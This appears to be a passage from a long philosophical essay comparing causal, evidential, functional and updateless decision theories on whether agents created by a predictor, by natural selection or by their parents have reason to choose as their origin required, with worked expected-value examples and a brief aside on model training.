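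An FDT agent's choice also depends on how Prometheus made his prediction. The calculation with p applies only if he worked through the person's reasoning. If he only checked a gene, let c be the chance that he creates someone with the agent's genes. The agent then compares c × (V + 100) with c × (V + 200) and takes both boxes, for the same reason that it smokes in the lesion problem. One of HonoreDB's readers makes this argument about predictions from "hard-wired" traits. An updateless EDT agent would still take one box, because the policy of taking one remains evidence that it has the gene.

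Omega doesn't tell you which method Prometheus used, but you can partly infer it from his accuracy. A single gene is unlikely to predict how someone will answer an unusual question about boxes decades later, so a maker who was right 99% of the time would probably have had to follow something like the person's actual reasoning. A maker who was right only slightly more often than chance could have relied on a family resemblance or a common temperament. If V is large, the updateless EDT agent would take one box from either maker, but the FDT agent would do so only for the maker who had followed its reasoning.

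## Do evolution and parents create the same reason?

In the second half of *You're in Newcomb's Box*, HonoreDB replaces the imaginary Prometheus with natural selection. Every living person descends from a long line of ancestors who all had children. HonoreDB calls natural selection Azathoth, after a mindless god in H. P. Lovecraft's stories, and argues that anyone who takes one box from Prometheus should also try to have as many descendants as possible. He finds this conclusion repugnant, so he wanted readers to refute him.

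### The argument from evolution

People often explain a thing by what it is for. A knife has a handle so that its user can hold it safely, and people have eyebrows to keep rain and sweat out of their eyes. These explanations are shorthand for saying that a designer or natural selection favoured designs that tended to be useful. Read literally, they would explain an earlier event by a later one.

According to HonoreDB, one-boxers say that the million dollars is in box B because the agent is going to leave box A behind. He argues that if this is a good explanation, it is equally good to say that you exist because you are going to have lots of children, so a one-boxer who values existing should have lots of children.

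This could be harmful, because natural selection favours whatever spreads an organism's genes, and HonoreDB thinks that in many situations this would mean cheating, rape or murder. He concludes that a one-boxer should weigh a lower chance of having existed against everything else they care about, and should make at least some sacrifices. It is unclear which sacrifices to make. One reader asks whether to copy the behaviour that helped their ancestors to have children or to do whatever would work best today, and HonoreDB fears that the answer could be both.

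HonoreDB anticipates the objection that modern people no longer live as their ancestors did. He replies that some of those ancestors are recent, and that you would almost certainly not exist if your own parents had lacked a genetic disposition to have children. He also anticipates the objection that nobody can bargain with a mindless process. He replies that a one-boxer would still take one box if Omega said that a physical law, not a predictor, determined whether there was money in it. He is right, since none of the theories that favour one-boxing requires the predictor to have a mind. But natural selection, unlike the law in his example, does not respond to what this particular agent will do.

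### Evolution does not model the agent

Natural selection makes genes more common when their carriers leave more surviving offspring. As one of HonoreDB's readers points out, nothing in this process resembles the agent's deliberation, so its results do not depend on the outcome of that deliberation. Many people exist who never have children, and in many species most individuals die without reproducing. Staying childless makes an agent's genes rarer in later generations without making its own birth any less likely.

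The knife example shows where the argument goes wrong. Like any other knife, one that nobody ever picks up has a handle because handles have been useful on knives in general. Likewise, a childless person has the organs and desires that helped their ancestors reproduce. These explanations concern what similar things did in the past, so they don't require this knife or this person to do anything.

Another reader of *You're in Newcomb's Box* illustrates the point with a box problem. A predictor with a good record plays once with everyone in the world. She expects everyone to take only B, so she always puts a million dollars in it. Box A holds a white elephant, which most people would rather not own but a few value at $1,000. Her prediction is therefore right for most people. But B holds the million for everyone, so the few who want the elephant should take both boxes.

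The calculation for Prometheus assumed that he was equally accurate about both kinds of person. The predictor in the elephant game is right about every one-boxer and wrong about every two-boxer, so she puts the same thing in B whatever the person's policy is. Natural selection has a similar record. Most people want children, so a forecast that everyone will have them would usually be right, but it would not distinguish the people who will from those who won't.

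HonoreDB is not entirely convinced. He imagines replacing Newcomb's predictor with a process trained on copies of every human mind so far, which is unaware that it is predicting anything. Or Omega might find the past player who most resembles you, and fill box B if and only if that player took one box. HonoreDB doubts that either change should alter the answer if the prizes differ enough. His examples show that a process can predict without understanding what it is doing. But both processes examine you before they produce a result, whereas natural selection acted only on your ancestors.

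The lack of a model also rules out the causal argument for obeying Prometheus, which relied on the chance that the agent was his simulation. One reader would take one box from Prometheus for roughly this reason but sees no such reason to obey evolution, because evolution doesn't require creating a thinking version of anyone to find out what they would do.

### The parents have already chosen

Another refutation grants that children tend to choose as their parents did. A commenter on *You're in Newcomb's Box* begins with an ordinary Newcomb predictor who is right 95% of the time. The expected values of the two choices stay the same if, instead of studying the agent, she bases her prediction on the choice of a similar person whose choice matches the agent's 95% of the time.

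Now suppose the similar people are the agent's parents, and "one-boxing" stands for having children. The child still has a 95% chance of choosing as they did. But the child exists only because its parents one-boxed, so the probability that they did is 1, and the million is in box B whatever the child does. Most children will take B alone and receive $1,000,000, while the 5% who choose differently from their parents will receive $1,001,000.

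The child already knows what its parents chose, so its own choice gives it no further evidence about theirs. The correlation therefore gives CDT and EDT agents no reason to have children, but an updateless agent sets that knowledge aside. Suppose that half of all possible parents would have children. A possible child with the policy of having children then has a 95% chance of existing, and one with the policy of staying childless has a 5% chance. An updateless EDT agent might give up a great deal for that difference. An FDT agent would first need to know why parents and children choose alike.

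One reader describes this kind of influence as a product of ignorance. If you know only that people tend to decide as their ancestors did, your decision to have children affects what you should expect of your ancestors. The more you learn about them in other ways, the less your decision adds to what you know, and you may discover that you never had any influence over what they did. The reader compares this to voting, where your decision to vote is some evidence of how similar people will vote but may add little because you already know a lot about other people. And if you decide using an argument that your ancestors never considered, you are not making the same decision they made.

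### A gene for an urge or a gene for deciding

A third refutation treats the case as a version of the smoking lesion. The lesion corresponds to genes that incline people to put virtue before reproduction, smoking to acting virtuously, and cancer to a smaller chance of having been born. Any theory that recommends smoking in the smoking lesion and one-boxing in Newcomb's problem, as FDT does, can therefore allow the agent to act virtuously.

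Another contributor to the discussion of *You're in Newcomb's Box* doubts the comparison with the lesion problem. In the lesion problem, the gene produces an urge, and a person who notices the urge can decide what to do about it without affecting their genes. In Newcomb's problem, the money depends on the final decision. Having children is also a final decision, so the contributor thinks it belongs with Newcomb's problem. The proponent of the lesion comparison answers that the decision determines whether the agent's genes pass to a later generation, but not whether the agent inherited them.

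The contributor then considers a gene instead of a person. Suppose a gene G shapes how its carriers decide whether to have children. If G led them to decide against it, the agent's ancestors who carried G would have had no children, and the agent would not exist. Those ancestors would have had children if G led them to decide in favour. An agent that sees its decision as the output of an algorithm that G helped to build may therefore think its decision settles what the same algorithm did in all those ancestors.

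A critic replies that this is false, because the agent exists, so its ancestors had children whether or not they carried G. But this reply treats the agent's existence as known, which an updateless agent refuses to do. A better reply is that G would have to make ancestors and descendants reason in the same way about the same question, which is far more than real genes seem to do.

Several of HonoreDB's readers give reasons to doubt that any human gene does this. One suggests that genes may influence sex drive too imprecisely to determine whether someone uses contraception, so a person could follow their urges and still avoid having children. Another says that someone who follows an explicit decision theory is overriding their instincts, so their choice no longer reveals much about their genes, unless a gene inclines people to adopt that theory. A defender of updateless choice suspects that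 the relevant correlations between ordinary people are low, but admits that this is only an intuition and he does not know how to calculate them.

HonoreDB's argument might still work for other creatures. One reader describes a planet where conditions barely change for a huge number of generations. Nothing survives from one age to the next except spores, so no generation can leave a message or build on what an earlier one learned. Each generation would face the same question as its ancestors, with the same information. The reader would take the argument seriously there, but not on a planet where people grow up in conditions completely unlike their ancestors'.

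Even on Earth, the argument could become stronger if people believed it. If many generations had children because of it, their descendants would have ancestors who reasoned as HonoreDB describes. One reader therefore worries that spreading the argument could do harm. Another doubts that the first people to consider it could have a good reason to act on it, because none of their ancestors had considered it.

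### Schwarz's father and child

Schwarz reduces the line of ancestors to a single father in a case he calls Procreation. You are deciding whether to have a child, which you are certain would make your life miserable, but you would rather live miserably than never have existed. You also have reason to believe that your father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended staying childless, he would probably have stayed childless and you would not exist. FDT therefore recommends having a child.

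A CDT agent with the same father stays childless and has a much better life. Schwarz objects that FDT agents do worse in this case, and he also objects to their reason for having children. He agrees that someone designing an agent should consider how others will respond to the agent's dispositions. But your father was not responding to your dispositions. He merely followed the same theory as you, and FDT counts this in favour of a choice that makes you miserable.

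*Defending Functional Decision Theory* puts numbers on the case. Life is worth $1,000,000 without children and $100,000 with them, and there is a 99% chance that your father did what FDT recommends. The expected values are:

- FDT recommends having a child: 0.99 × $100,000 = $99,000
- FDT recommends staying childless: 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000

A CDT agent takes its existence as given, so it compares $100,000 with $1,000,000 and stays childless. The defence is that the two agents face different problems, because only an FDT agent has a father who shares its theory. The proposed alternative is a version in which the father followed the same procedure as the child, whatever it was. In that version, FDT agents have children and live miserably, while CDT agents almost never exist.

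Heighn, in *The omnizoid—Heighn FDT Debate #1*, adds a version in which the father followed CDT, and claims that FDT children would live happily without children of their own while CDT children would not exist. This cannot be right as stated, because a CDT father who faced that choice would have stayed childless whatever theory his child would follow, so neither kind of child would exist unless he made a mistake. The shared-procedure version avoids this problem, although it is also disputed whether that version is a fair test of the two theories.

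A commenter objects to the shared-procedure version because you already exist. The commenter argues that you can say FDT does better only if you care how many possible versions of yourself exist, which is a matter of preference. The reply is that your procedure runs once or twice in history, depending on its output. It runs first in your father. If its output is to have a child, it runs again in you; otherwise, you never exist. If you start from the fact that you exist, then your father had a child, and if you are certain to choose as he did, you have nothing left to decide.

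### Whether the father faced the same choice

Schwarz's readers raise a problem about the father. If having a child made him miserable too, then he also needed a reason to have one. Under FDT, he could have such a reason only if his own existence had depended on his father's choice, and so on back through the family. The first ancestor in the line had no such reason, so he would have stayed childless and none of his descendants would have existed.

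Schwarz replies that he said only that you have reason to believe your father faced the same choice, and that you could be wrong. That is enough to make the case consistent, but it shows how much the case depends on what you don't know. If everyone in the family has the same beliefs about their father, the procedure receives the same information each time and gives the same answer. The first ancestor must share these beliefs, although in his case they are false. If he knew that he was the first, he would face a different question, and you could infer nothing about your answer from his.

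Real people usually know a good deal about how their parents came to have them. A man whose father wanted a large family, or didn't plan to have a child at all, has strong evidence that his father never weighed misery against the chance of not having existed. One of Heighn's readers similarly doubts that FDT recommends having a child in Schwarz's case when nobody has explained why the agent's decision should be correlated with his father's.

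The strength of the connection can be made explicit. Let a childless life be worth 100, life as a parent 20 and never existing 0. Let q be the probability that the father ran the same procedure as the child. If he did not, he would have had a child anyway. The two policies are worth:

- have a child: q × 20 + (1 − q) × 20 = 20
- stay childless: q × 0 + (1 − q) × 100 = 100 × (1 − q)

Having a child is the better policy only if q is greater than 0.8. This threshold is the fraction of life's value that the agent would lose by becoming a parent. If life as a parent were worth 90, the threshold would be only 0.1.

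The rate at which parents and children choose alike overstates q, because they can make the same choice without sharing any reasoning. Suppose that 90% of people in the child's position have children. A father who would have had a child anyway then matches his child 90% of the time, even if they share no reasoning. If the overall rate of agreement is 95%, then q + 0.9 × (1 − q) = 0.95, so q is only 0.5. If life as a parent is worth 20, the childless policy is clearly better, since it is worth 50.

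A small q could matter more over a long line of ancestors. Suppose twenty successive ancestors each had an independent 10% chance of having run the child's procedure, and would otherwise have had children. An agent with the childless policy exists only if none of the twenty ran it. The chance of that is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, so the policy is worth about 12 and the agent should have a child. This is a better argument for HonoreDB's conclusion than his analogy with knives and eyebrows.

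But the twenty chances are probably not independent. If one ancestor did not reason like the child because nobody had yet thought of such arguments, the others probably did not either. In the extreme case, there is a 10% chance that all twenty ran the procedure and a 90% chance that none did. The childless policy is then worth 90, the same as with one ancestor.

### Telling prediction from selection

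These replies all rely on a distinction between a process that follows an agent's reasoning and one that responds to a trait merely correlated with it. William MacAskill, in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, argues that this distinction is arbitrary. Suppose a physical condition, like the smoking lesion, inclines people to take one box and also causes money to appear in box B. FDT recommends taking both boxes. Now suppose the condition leads to money in B only because someone checks for it and fills the box of anyone who has it. MacAskill presumes that FDT now recommends taking one box, because someone is making a prediction, and he asks why that should matter, since this person could barely understand what they are doing. In a series of cases where the condition gradually becomes more like a predictor, some tiny change must reverse FDT's advice.

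*Defending Functional Decision Theory* rejects MacAskill's presumption. Someone who only checks for the condition is not computing what the agent computes, so an FDT agent takes both boxes in either case. Intelligence doesn't settle whether a predictor computes what the agent does, since a mindless machine could and an intelligent doctor reading a blood test might not.

The gradual series is less troubling if dependence comes in degrees. In the example with the father, raising q from 0.79 to 0.81 reverses the advice, but the two policies have almost the same value at that point. Any theory that compares expected values will have such thresholds. We would still need a way to measure q.

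MacAskill also doubts that there is always a fact about whether two things run the same procedure. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign whenever an ordinary one doesn't, and vice versa. If the sign means the same thing in that country as it does here, the calculator computes the negative of each answer. If it means the opposite, the calculator does the same sums in a different notation. The defence's reply is that the two calculators depend on the same underlying sum under either interpretation. That seems right for calculators, but it's much harder to say what a father and a child have in common when one thought about money and family duty and the other is thinking about decision theory.

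One commenter on *The Smoking Lesion* argues that if some of the information inside a person is enough to prove what they will do, then simulating that part of them counts as a relevant simulation of the person. On this view, a lesion that matched people's choices perfectly would be no different from Newcomb's predictor. But someone has to carry out the proof, and a doctor who has noticed that every patient with the lesion smokes can forecast the next patient's behaviour without proving anything about how that patient thinks.

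This suggests a test that compares two possible agents who are alike in everything the maker or process took into account, but who would reason their way to different choices. If the maker would have treated them differently, she followed their reasoning and was predicting them. If not, the agent may still exist because someone else worked through the same reasoning about the same question, as in the shared-procedure version of Schwarz's case. If neither is true, the agent is at most the product of selection on a correlated trait.

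| What the agent's existence depended on | Example | CDT or EDT, knowing that it exists | FDT | Updateless EDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A prediction that followed its reasoning | Prometheus | no reason | reason | reason |
| An earlier run of its procedure | Father with the same procedure | no reason | reason | reason |
| A trait correlated with its choice | Natural selection | no reason | no reason | reason |

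The table shows whether each kind of agent has a reason to choose as its origin required, ignoring the possibility that the agent is a simulation. The strength of any such reason depends on the probabilities and on what the agent would have to give up.

Human parents may seem more like Prometheus than evolution does, because they can have expectations about their children. HonoreDB thinks some parents were confident that their child would turn out a certain way, and would not have had the child otherwise. Katsaris imagines a mother who has a child because she is 99.9% sure it will support the Boston Celtics. He thinks it would be insane for the child to support the team for that reason. An FDT agent can agree with him about this child, because before conception there was no particular person whose reasoning the mother could follow. She must have relied on family habits and on how she planned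 to raise the child. Parents can more plausibly share a way of reasoning with their child than predict the child's reasoning.

Machine learning can involve all three relations. In a common form of training, a program runs a model on many tasks, scores its outputs and adjusts its parameters to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The scores depend only on what earlier versions of the model did. Two sets of parameters that behave identically in training will score the same, even if they would behave differently in a situation that never came up. For a choice in such a situation, training selects on a correlated trait, and an FDT agent has no more reason to choose what training favoured than a person has to have as many descendants as possible.

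If the same choice did come up in training, the model is more like the child in the shared-procedure case. An earlier version faced the choice, and the present parameters result partly from what it did. The strength of the connection depends on how much the relevant reasoning has changed since then. The connection is stronger if a developer runs the finished model on that choice and releases it only if it chooses as she wants. Like Prometheus when he predicts by simulation, she has run the agent's own procedure before making her decision.

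## Is the rational act the one that successful agents are disposed to choose?

If a developer releases only models that pass her test, the models in the world will mostly be ones that pass it, and if Prometheus does the creating, the people in it will mostly be ones who leave box A behind. A defender of honouring one's origins can generalise from these cases and argue that agents disposed to choose as their makers wanted exist more often than other agents and get more of what they value. A theory of rational choice is supposed to tell agents how to get what they value, so on this view the rational act is the one these agents are disposed to choose.

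The argument moves from a claim about dispositions to a claim about acts. Decision theorists disagree about whether this step is sound, and they often discuss it using the example of a traveller who already exists when he makes his bargain.

### Parfit's hitchhiker

In a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, an agent is dying in the desert when a driver stops. She will take the agent to the city if the agent agrees to withdraw $1,000 there and pay her. She can't enforce the agreement once they arrive, but she can detect lies with 99% accuracy. Yudkowsky and Soares suppose that dying in the desert would be as bad for the agent as losing $1,000,000.

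Once it reaches the city, a CDT agent keeps its money, because paying can't cause a rescue that has already happened. An EDT agent also keeps it, because it already knows that it is safe and paying would only mean losing $1,000. Both can foresee this in the desert, so neither can sincerely promise to pay, and the driver will probably leave them there. If she is equally accurate about people who would pay and people who wouldn't, the two dispositions are worth:

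- disposed to pay: 0.99 × (−$1,000) + 0.01 × (−$1,000,000) = −$10,990
- disposed to keep the money: 0.99 × (−$1,000,000) + 0.01 × $0 = −$990,000

An FDT agent pays, and so it usually gets the ride.

The case separates the promise in the desert, the disposition to pay that the driver detects, and the payment at the cash machine. A person can promise without being disposed to pay, and the driver is looking for this lie. A person can also be disposed to pay without promising, and a driver who could see this would not need a promise. The disposition gets the person rescued, at the cost of a payment that comes too late to help them.

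Yudkowsky and Soares note that Parfit's hitchhiker has the same structure as transparent Newcomb, yet some philosophers would pay the driver in the first and take both boxes in the second. They suspect that the framing explains this, because death in the desert is vivid and refusing to pay betrays a rescuer. An agent that owes its existence to a prediction has already received the benefit, like the hitchhiker at the cash machine, but it was never stranded and made no promise, so the only question left is how the disposition bears on the act.

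### Rational dispositions and irrational acts

According to Schwarz, decision theorists commonly accept that it can be better to be irrational. In one example, a blackmailer threatens to reveal a man's indiscretion, although this would also expose her as a blackmailer. Paying her would hurt the man less than exposure would, so she expects him to pay and makes the threat. If she knew that he would rather ruin them both than pay, she would leave him alone, so he would be better off with that disposition. Schwarz still thinks that the man should pay once she has threatened him.

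MacAskill, in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, generalizes this into what he calls global causal decision theory, which applies the causal test to anything we might evaluate, including acts, characters and rules. On this view, the hitchhiker should make himself into someone who will pay, if he can, because this will cause the driver to rescue him. Paying is still the wrong act once he is in the city. MacAskill sees no contradiction in calling the disposition rational and the act irrational, because they are different things.

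This view gives an agent that already exists less reason to be disposed to pay than it gives the hitchhiker. The hitchhiker can consider which disposition would benefit him most while he is still in the desert. The created agent can consider this only after its creation, when changing its character can no longer help to bring it into existence. A disposition to honour its origin would benefit the agent only if other people later treated it better for having that disposition. Its maker can consider the question before creating the agent, and if she wants her $1,000, she should give it a disposition to pay. Global causal decision theory can therefore give the maker a reason to create an agent that pays without giving the agent a reason to pay.

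The maker could also change what the agent wants. Schwarz notes that a man proud enough to prefer mutual ruin to giving in acts rationally, by causal standards, when he refuses to pay a blackmailer. Schwarz says that if he were designing an agent to succeed in a world like ours, he would build a CDT agent that cares what happens to others. An agent that wanted its maker to prosper would have an ordinary causal reason to give her money. But that reason would be just as strong if she had started the agent without predicting anything.

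Yudkowsky and Soares reject the split between rational dispositions and rational acts. They argue that if it is rational to bind oneself to an act, it should also be rational to behave predictably as though one had. They imagine parents hiding decision theory textbooks from their daughter for fear that she will adopt the "correct" theory and do worse. MacAskill answers that the best theory for a daughter to follow depends on the world she lives in. If people burned followers of FDT at the stake, he would want her to follow anything else. He is also glad that he doesn't follow any of these theories from moment to moment, because the calculations would overwhelm him and rules of thumb work better.

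### What a causal agent would bind itself to

Yudkowsky and Soares also expect a correct theory to endorse its own use, and CDT doesn't. Suppose a CDT agent can permanently rewrite itself at noon. One predictor examined it at 11 a.m. and another will examine it at 1 p.m. Each offers the usual Newcomb boxes and is right 99% of the time. By making itself take one box from the later predictor, the agent raises the chance that she fills box B from 1% to 99%. This is worth $980,000, less the $1,000 it leaves in box A. Making itself take one box from the earlier predictor would also cost $1,000 but gain nothing, because she has already filled box B or left it empty. The agent therefore rewrites itself to take one box from the later predictor and both boxes from the earlier one.

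In general, a CDT agent would choose to stop following CDT in future problems of this kind but keep following it in any that had already begun. Yudkowsky and Soares regard this as a sign that CDT is not the right theory, though they report that some causal theorists, including Simon Burgess and James Joyce, accept that a rational agent can be inconsistent over time. The agent does have a consistent reason for treating the two predictors differently, because rewriting itself at noon can affect a prediction made at one o'clock but not one made at eleven.

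A created agent always comes too late to influence its maker's prediction in this way, so a CDT agent would not bind itself to honour its own creation, even if it had complete power over its future character. The exception is an agent that thinks it may be its maker's simulation, because it might still affect her decision. A CDT agent might bind itself to reward someone who will decide next year whether to start more copies of it, if it wants those copies to exist. It would certainly bind itself to pay drivers.

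Before playing transparent Newcomb, an EDT agent would pay for a blindfold, because it knows that seeing a full box B would lead it to take both boxes. If the predictor takes the blindfold into account, the agent's expected winnings rise from $11,000 to $990,000, so it should be willing to pay up to $979,000 not to see the money. Yudkowsky and Soares count this against EDT, because they think a rational agent should never expect to be worse off for having more information. A created agent couldn't use a blindfold, since it can't consider the problem without having evidence that it exists.

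### Two ways of keeping score

Schwarz doubts that FDT agents do better than CDT agents. He imagines a person who can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1 and who will never face a similar threat again. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay, but she sometimes makes mistakes. A CDT agent who is threatened pays the dollar, and an FDT agent who is threatened refuses and is ruined. But FDT agents are rarely threatened, because the blackmailer seldom expects them to pay. CDT does better if we measure only the payoff after the threat is made, while FDT may do better if we count every situation that an agent's disposition leads to.

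Schwarz agrees that the second measure makes sense for an engineer who wants to build an agent that does as well as possible over its lifetime. But even she shouldn't always choose FDT, since someone might punish agents that follow it. Schwarz prefers to judge decision theories by their results across a wide range of problems, however those problems arose. He thinks selfish CDT agents generally do better by this test, but admits he can't prove that his test is the better measure.

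Comparing the agents who happen to be in a given situation is the wrong way to apply Schwarz's test. In a problem called XOR blackmail, a homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and perfectly accurate predictor finds out whether the rumour is true. He sends her a letter asking for $1,000 only if either there are no termites and she will pay, or there are termites and she won't. Suppose 100 out of every 1,000 houses have termites.

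| Policy on receiving the letter | Loss for each person who receives it | Total loss for 1,000 households |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | $1,000 | $100,900,000 |
| Refuse | $1,000,000 | $100,000,000 |

Among people who receive the letter, those who pay lose far less, but only because people who would pay never receive it when they have termites. Paying doesn't get rid of any termites, and it costs an extra $900,000 across all the households. EDT agents pay, while CDT and FDT agents refuse. Schwarz's test gives the right answer if we compare the two acts while holding fixed whether the house has termites.

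Counting created agents requires similar care. Two-boxers do worse with Prometheus only if never existing counts as a loss, whereas people who would refuse to pay the driver clearly do worse, because she leaves them behind and they die. A kind of agent can also be more numerous without being successful by its own standards. There are billions of chickens because people find them useful, but that doesn't mean they live well.

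Abram Demski offers a more precise measure in his comments on MacAskill's essay. He would judge a policy by its expected value before the agent has observed anything, using the probabilities that define the problem. MacAskill objects that this would make people ignore what they learn. Suppose he used to think he preferred avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but has since tasted both and found he prefers hummus. By his earlier beliefs, avocado is the better choice. Demski replies that the best policy, even by those earlier beliefs, is to eat whichever sandwich one turns out to prefer. Choosing a policy in advance usually leads to the same act as choosing after one has the evidence, but the acts can differ when something else in the problem, such as a predictor, responds to the policy.

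### Fair and unfair problems

Causal theorists standardly explain why two-boxers end up poorer by saying that Newcomb's predictor rewards irrational people. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a problem can be rigged this way. They imagine a predictor who rewards only people who always pick the option that comes first in the alphabet. Following that rule works well there, but that doesn't make it rational.

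They informally call a problem fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves in that problem. They consider Newcomb's problem fair because the predictor responds only to how many boxes an agent will take, not to how the agent reasons. They know of no fair problem in which FDT does worse than a rival theory. By their definition, Prometheus's problem is also fair. A maker who scrapped every agent that reasoned causally, whatever it would choose, would set an unfair problem. Schwarz's original version of Procreation is also unfair, because the child's existence depends on which theory the father followed.

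Schwarz replies that this definition of fairness favours FDT, because the theories disagree about what "depends" means. If it means evidential dependence, EDT will often do best. If it means causal dependence, Newcomb's problem is unfair, because the outcome also depends on what is already in box B, which the agent can't control. Yudkowsky and Soares admit a further difficulty with cases where someone punishes everyone who acts the same way as a copy of a certain FDT agent. That agent will always lose, even though the punishment depends only on what people do. This seems unfair to the agent, but nobody has found a general way to construct an equivalent problem for followers of other theories.

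Demski thinks a precise version is possible if we draw each problem as a tree of chance events and choices. Such a tree can show what an agent does at each point but not a reward for reasoning in a particular way, so it can't represent an unfair problem. The best policy is the one with the highest expected value from the start of the tree. This makes precise the claim that updateless agents do best, but only by adopting their measure of success, a measure that a causal theorist has already rejected.

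One problem treats followers of every theory alike. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, by Soares and Levinstein, Death meets you in Damascus and announces that he will come for you tomorrow. You can stay, or pay $1 to flee to Aleppo. Yesterday he predicted perfectly where you would be, and he will go there. You value your life at $1,000. If you expect to stay, CDT tells you to flee, and if you expect to flee, it tells you to stay. On Joyce's account, deliberation ends when both options look equally good, which happens when you give yourself a 50.05% chance of staying:

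- stay: 0.4995 × $1,000 = $499.50
- flee: 0.5005 × $1,000 − $1 = $499.50

You will die in either city, and if you flee you will have wasted a dollar.

Yudkowsky and Soares then offer you, for $1, a random coin that Death can't predict. If you let the coin decide, you have a 50% chance of surviving. A CDT agent values tossing it at 0.5 × $1,000 − 0.5 × $1 = $499.50, the same as its other options, and declines to pay, so it gives up its only real chance of survival. Schwarz says that most causal theorists would deny that CDT goes wrong in cases like this. But they can't explain the result by saying that Death rewards irrational people, so I find this a stronger objection to CDT than the fact that two-boxers end up poorer.

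### Bomb

MacAskill's main objection to FDT is a case in which its advice seems disastrous. You must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn you slowly to death if you take that box. Right is empty, and taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor simulated you to find out which box you would take, and she put the bomb in Left only if she expected you to take Right. She errs once in a trillion trillion cases. She left a note saying that she expected you to take Right. You are the last person in the universe, and nobody will ever predict your choices again.

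CDT and EDT agents pay the $100. An FDT agent takes Left. Let L be the amount, in dollars, that burning to death would cost you. The two policies for someone who sees the bomb have expected costs of about:

- take Left: L ÷ 10²⁴
- take Right: $100

Left is the better policy unless L is more than $10²⁶. Anyone who drives across town to save $100 accepts a far greater risk of a terrible death than this policy carries.

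This calculation assumes that the simulated person also saw a bomb. A commenter on MacAskill's essay points out that this isn't stated in the story. If the simulated person saw an empty Left box, the prediction depended only on what you would do if you saw no bomb. You can then take Left when it is empty and pay the $100 to take Right when Left holds a bomb, and even an updateless agent will do this.

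If the simulated person did see a bomb, you might be that person. Someone disposed to take Left sees a bomb in every simulation but almost never in reality, so on seeing one, they should be nearly certain they are the simulation. Taking Left would then cause the real person to save $100. The commenter replies that this wouldn't persuade someone who cares only about themselves, because taking Left can only harm them. Another reader says even a selfish person would want to bind themselves to Left before opening their eyes. The commenter agrees, but doesn't know how to answer someone who says they made no such commitment and should now take Right.

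MacAskill can avoid the question by stipulating that you know you are real. His argument then rests on a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, under which you should choose the act with the best result if you know what state the world is in and what each act will bring. You know that Left will kill you and that Right will cost you $100, so by this principle you should choose Right. He adds that similar principles would cover near certainty, so objecting that nobody is ever completely certain does not answer the argument.

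Demski defends choosing Left by comparing you to a gambler who has lost a bet at excellent odds. The bet was still a good one, and in Bomb the odds were a trillion trillion to one in favor of avoiding both the fire and the $100 cost. He thinks a decision problem should include an account of how agents come to face it. If we were told only that Left is deadly and Right costs $100, he says, FDT would treat this as a completely different problem.

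A causal theorist can object that a gambler who has lost can't take back the bet, whereas you can still choose Right. Demski's best answer is that anyone who would choose Right never had those odds, because the predictor would have foreseen their choice and they would almost always have found a bomb.

The two sides agree about the odds, what you know and what each box will do to you. They disagree about whether a rational choice must be the best one from the point the agent has reached, or must belong to the plan that was best at the start. Schwarz takes the first view, and says that how a situation came about is generally irrelevant to which choice in it is right. Demski takes the second. Pointing out that one kind of agent is more successful can't settle this, because the two sides measure success from different points.

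FDT's advice depends heavily on how often the predictor errs. In a blackmail problem that Yudkowsky and Soares describe, refusing to pay $1,000 leads to $1,000,000 in damage, and the blackmailer makes her threat only if she expects the agent to pay. If she wrongly threatens 0.09% of the agents who would refuse, refusing costs $900 on average, so an FDT agent refuses even after receiving the threat. If the rate is above 0.1%, it pays. The same reasoning applies to Bomb, where one of MacAskill's readers thinks you are more likely to be misinformed about the predictor than she is to have made such a rare mistake. If the predictor's real error rate were one in a million, an FDT agent would pay the $100 whenever it valued avoiding the fire at more than $100 million.

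Creation cases are easier for FDT than Bomb is. Someone who takes Left is in a situation that their policy almost never leads to, and they suffer all of the policy's harm and get none of its benefit. An agent that pays the programmer who started it is where its policy normally leads, like a hitchhiker who has reached the city. One could therefore honour a policy only when it has worked as expected, and so pay the driver and the programmer but refuse to take Left. An agent that followed this rule would lose $100 almost every time it faced Bomb, because the predictor would foresee it taking Right, but it would still get its ride out of the desert.

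## Are such reasons moral or self-interested?

An agent that pays its maker in order to be the kind of agent she creates seems to be acting for its own sake. The calculation for Prometheus assumed this by assigning a value, V, to the agent's existence and zero to its never having existed. Several philosophers think the two can't be compared, because someone who never exists has missed nothing.

### Whether existing is better than never existing

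The philosopher John Broome gives an argument for this view, which Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2015), in *The Value of Existence*, set out and reject. It has four steps:

1. Suppose that it is better for a person to live than never to have lived.
2. Then, if she had never lived, that would have been worse for her.
3. But in that case she would not have existed, and nothing can be worse for someone who doesn't exist.
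4. So it can't be better for her to live.

Arrhenius and Rabinowicz reject the second step. They treat "better for" as a relation between two states of affairs and a person. States of affairs are abstract, so we can compare them whether or not they are actual, but the relation holds only if the person exists. A woman who exists can truly say that living is better for her than never having lived. It doesn't follow that never living would have been worse for her if she had never lived, because she would not have existed for the relation to hold.

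Arrhenius and Rabinowicz suggest imagining a guardian angel who cares about only one person, and asking what the angel would prefer for her sake. The angel would prefer a good life to no life, and no life to a wretched one. This comparison doesn't require assigning any level of welfare to someone who doesn't exist. Melinda Roberts assigns such a person zero welfare, which Arrhenius and Rabinowicz call nonsensical because there is nobody to have it. Ingmar Persson holds that things can be worse for a person even in a world where she never exists, a claim that Bykvist and Campbell call seemingly paradoxical in *Persson's Merely Possible Persons* (2020).

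An agent choosing a policy needs a weaker assumption than any of these views. Broome himself accepts that a person may prefer one history of the world to another even if she exists in only one of them. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz doubt that such a preference determines what is good for her, but an agent can still act on it. V is then how much the agent would give up for the world to contain it.

If Broome is right, an agent that cares only about its own good can't count never having existed as a loss. It can compare only the $100 and the $200, so it takes both boxes from Prometheus. If Arrhenius and Rabinowicz are right, or if the agent prefers worlds that contain it, existing can be given the value that the updateless argument requires, though the argument still won't persuade a causal theorist.

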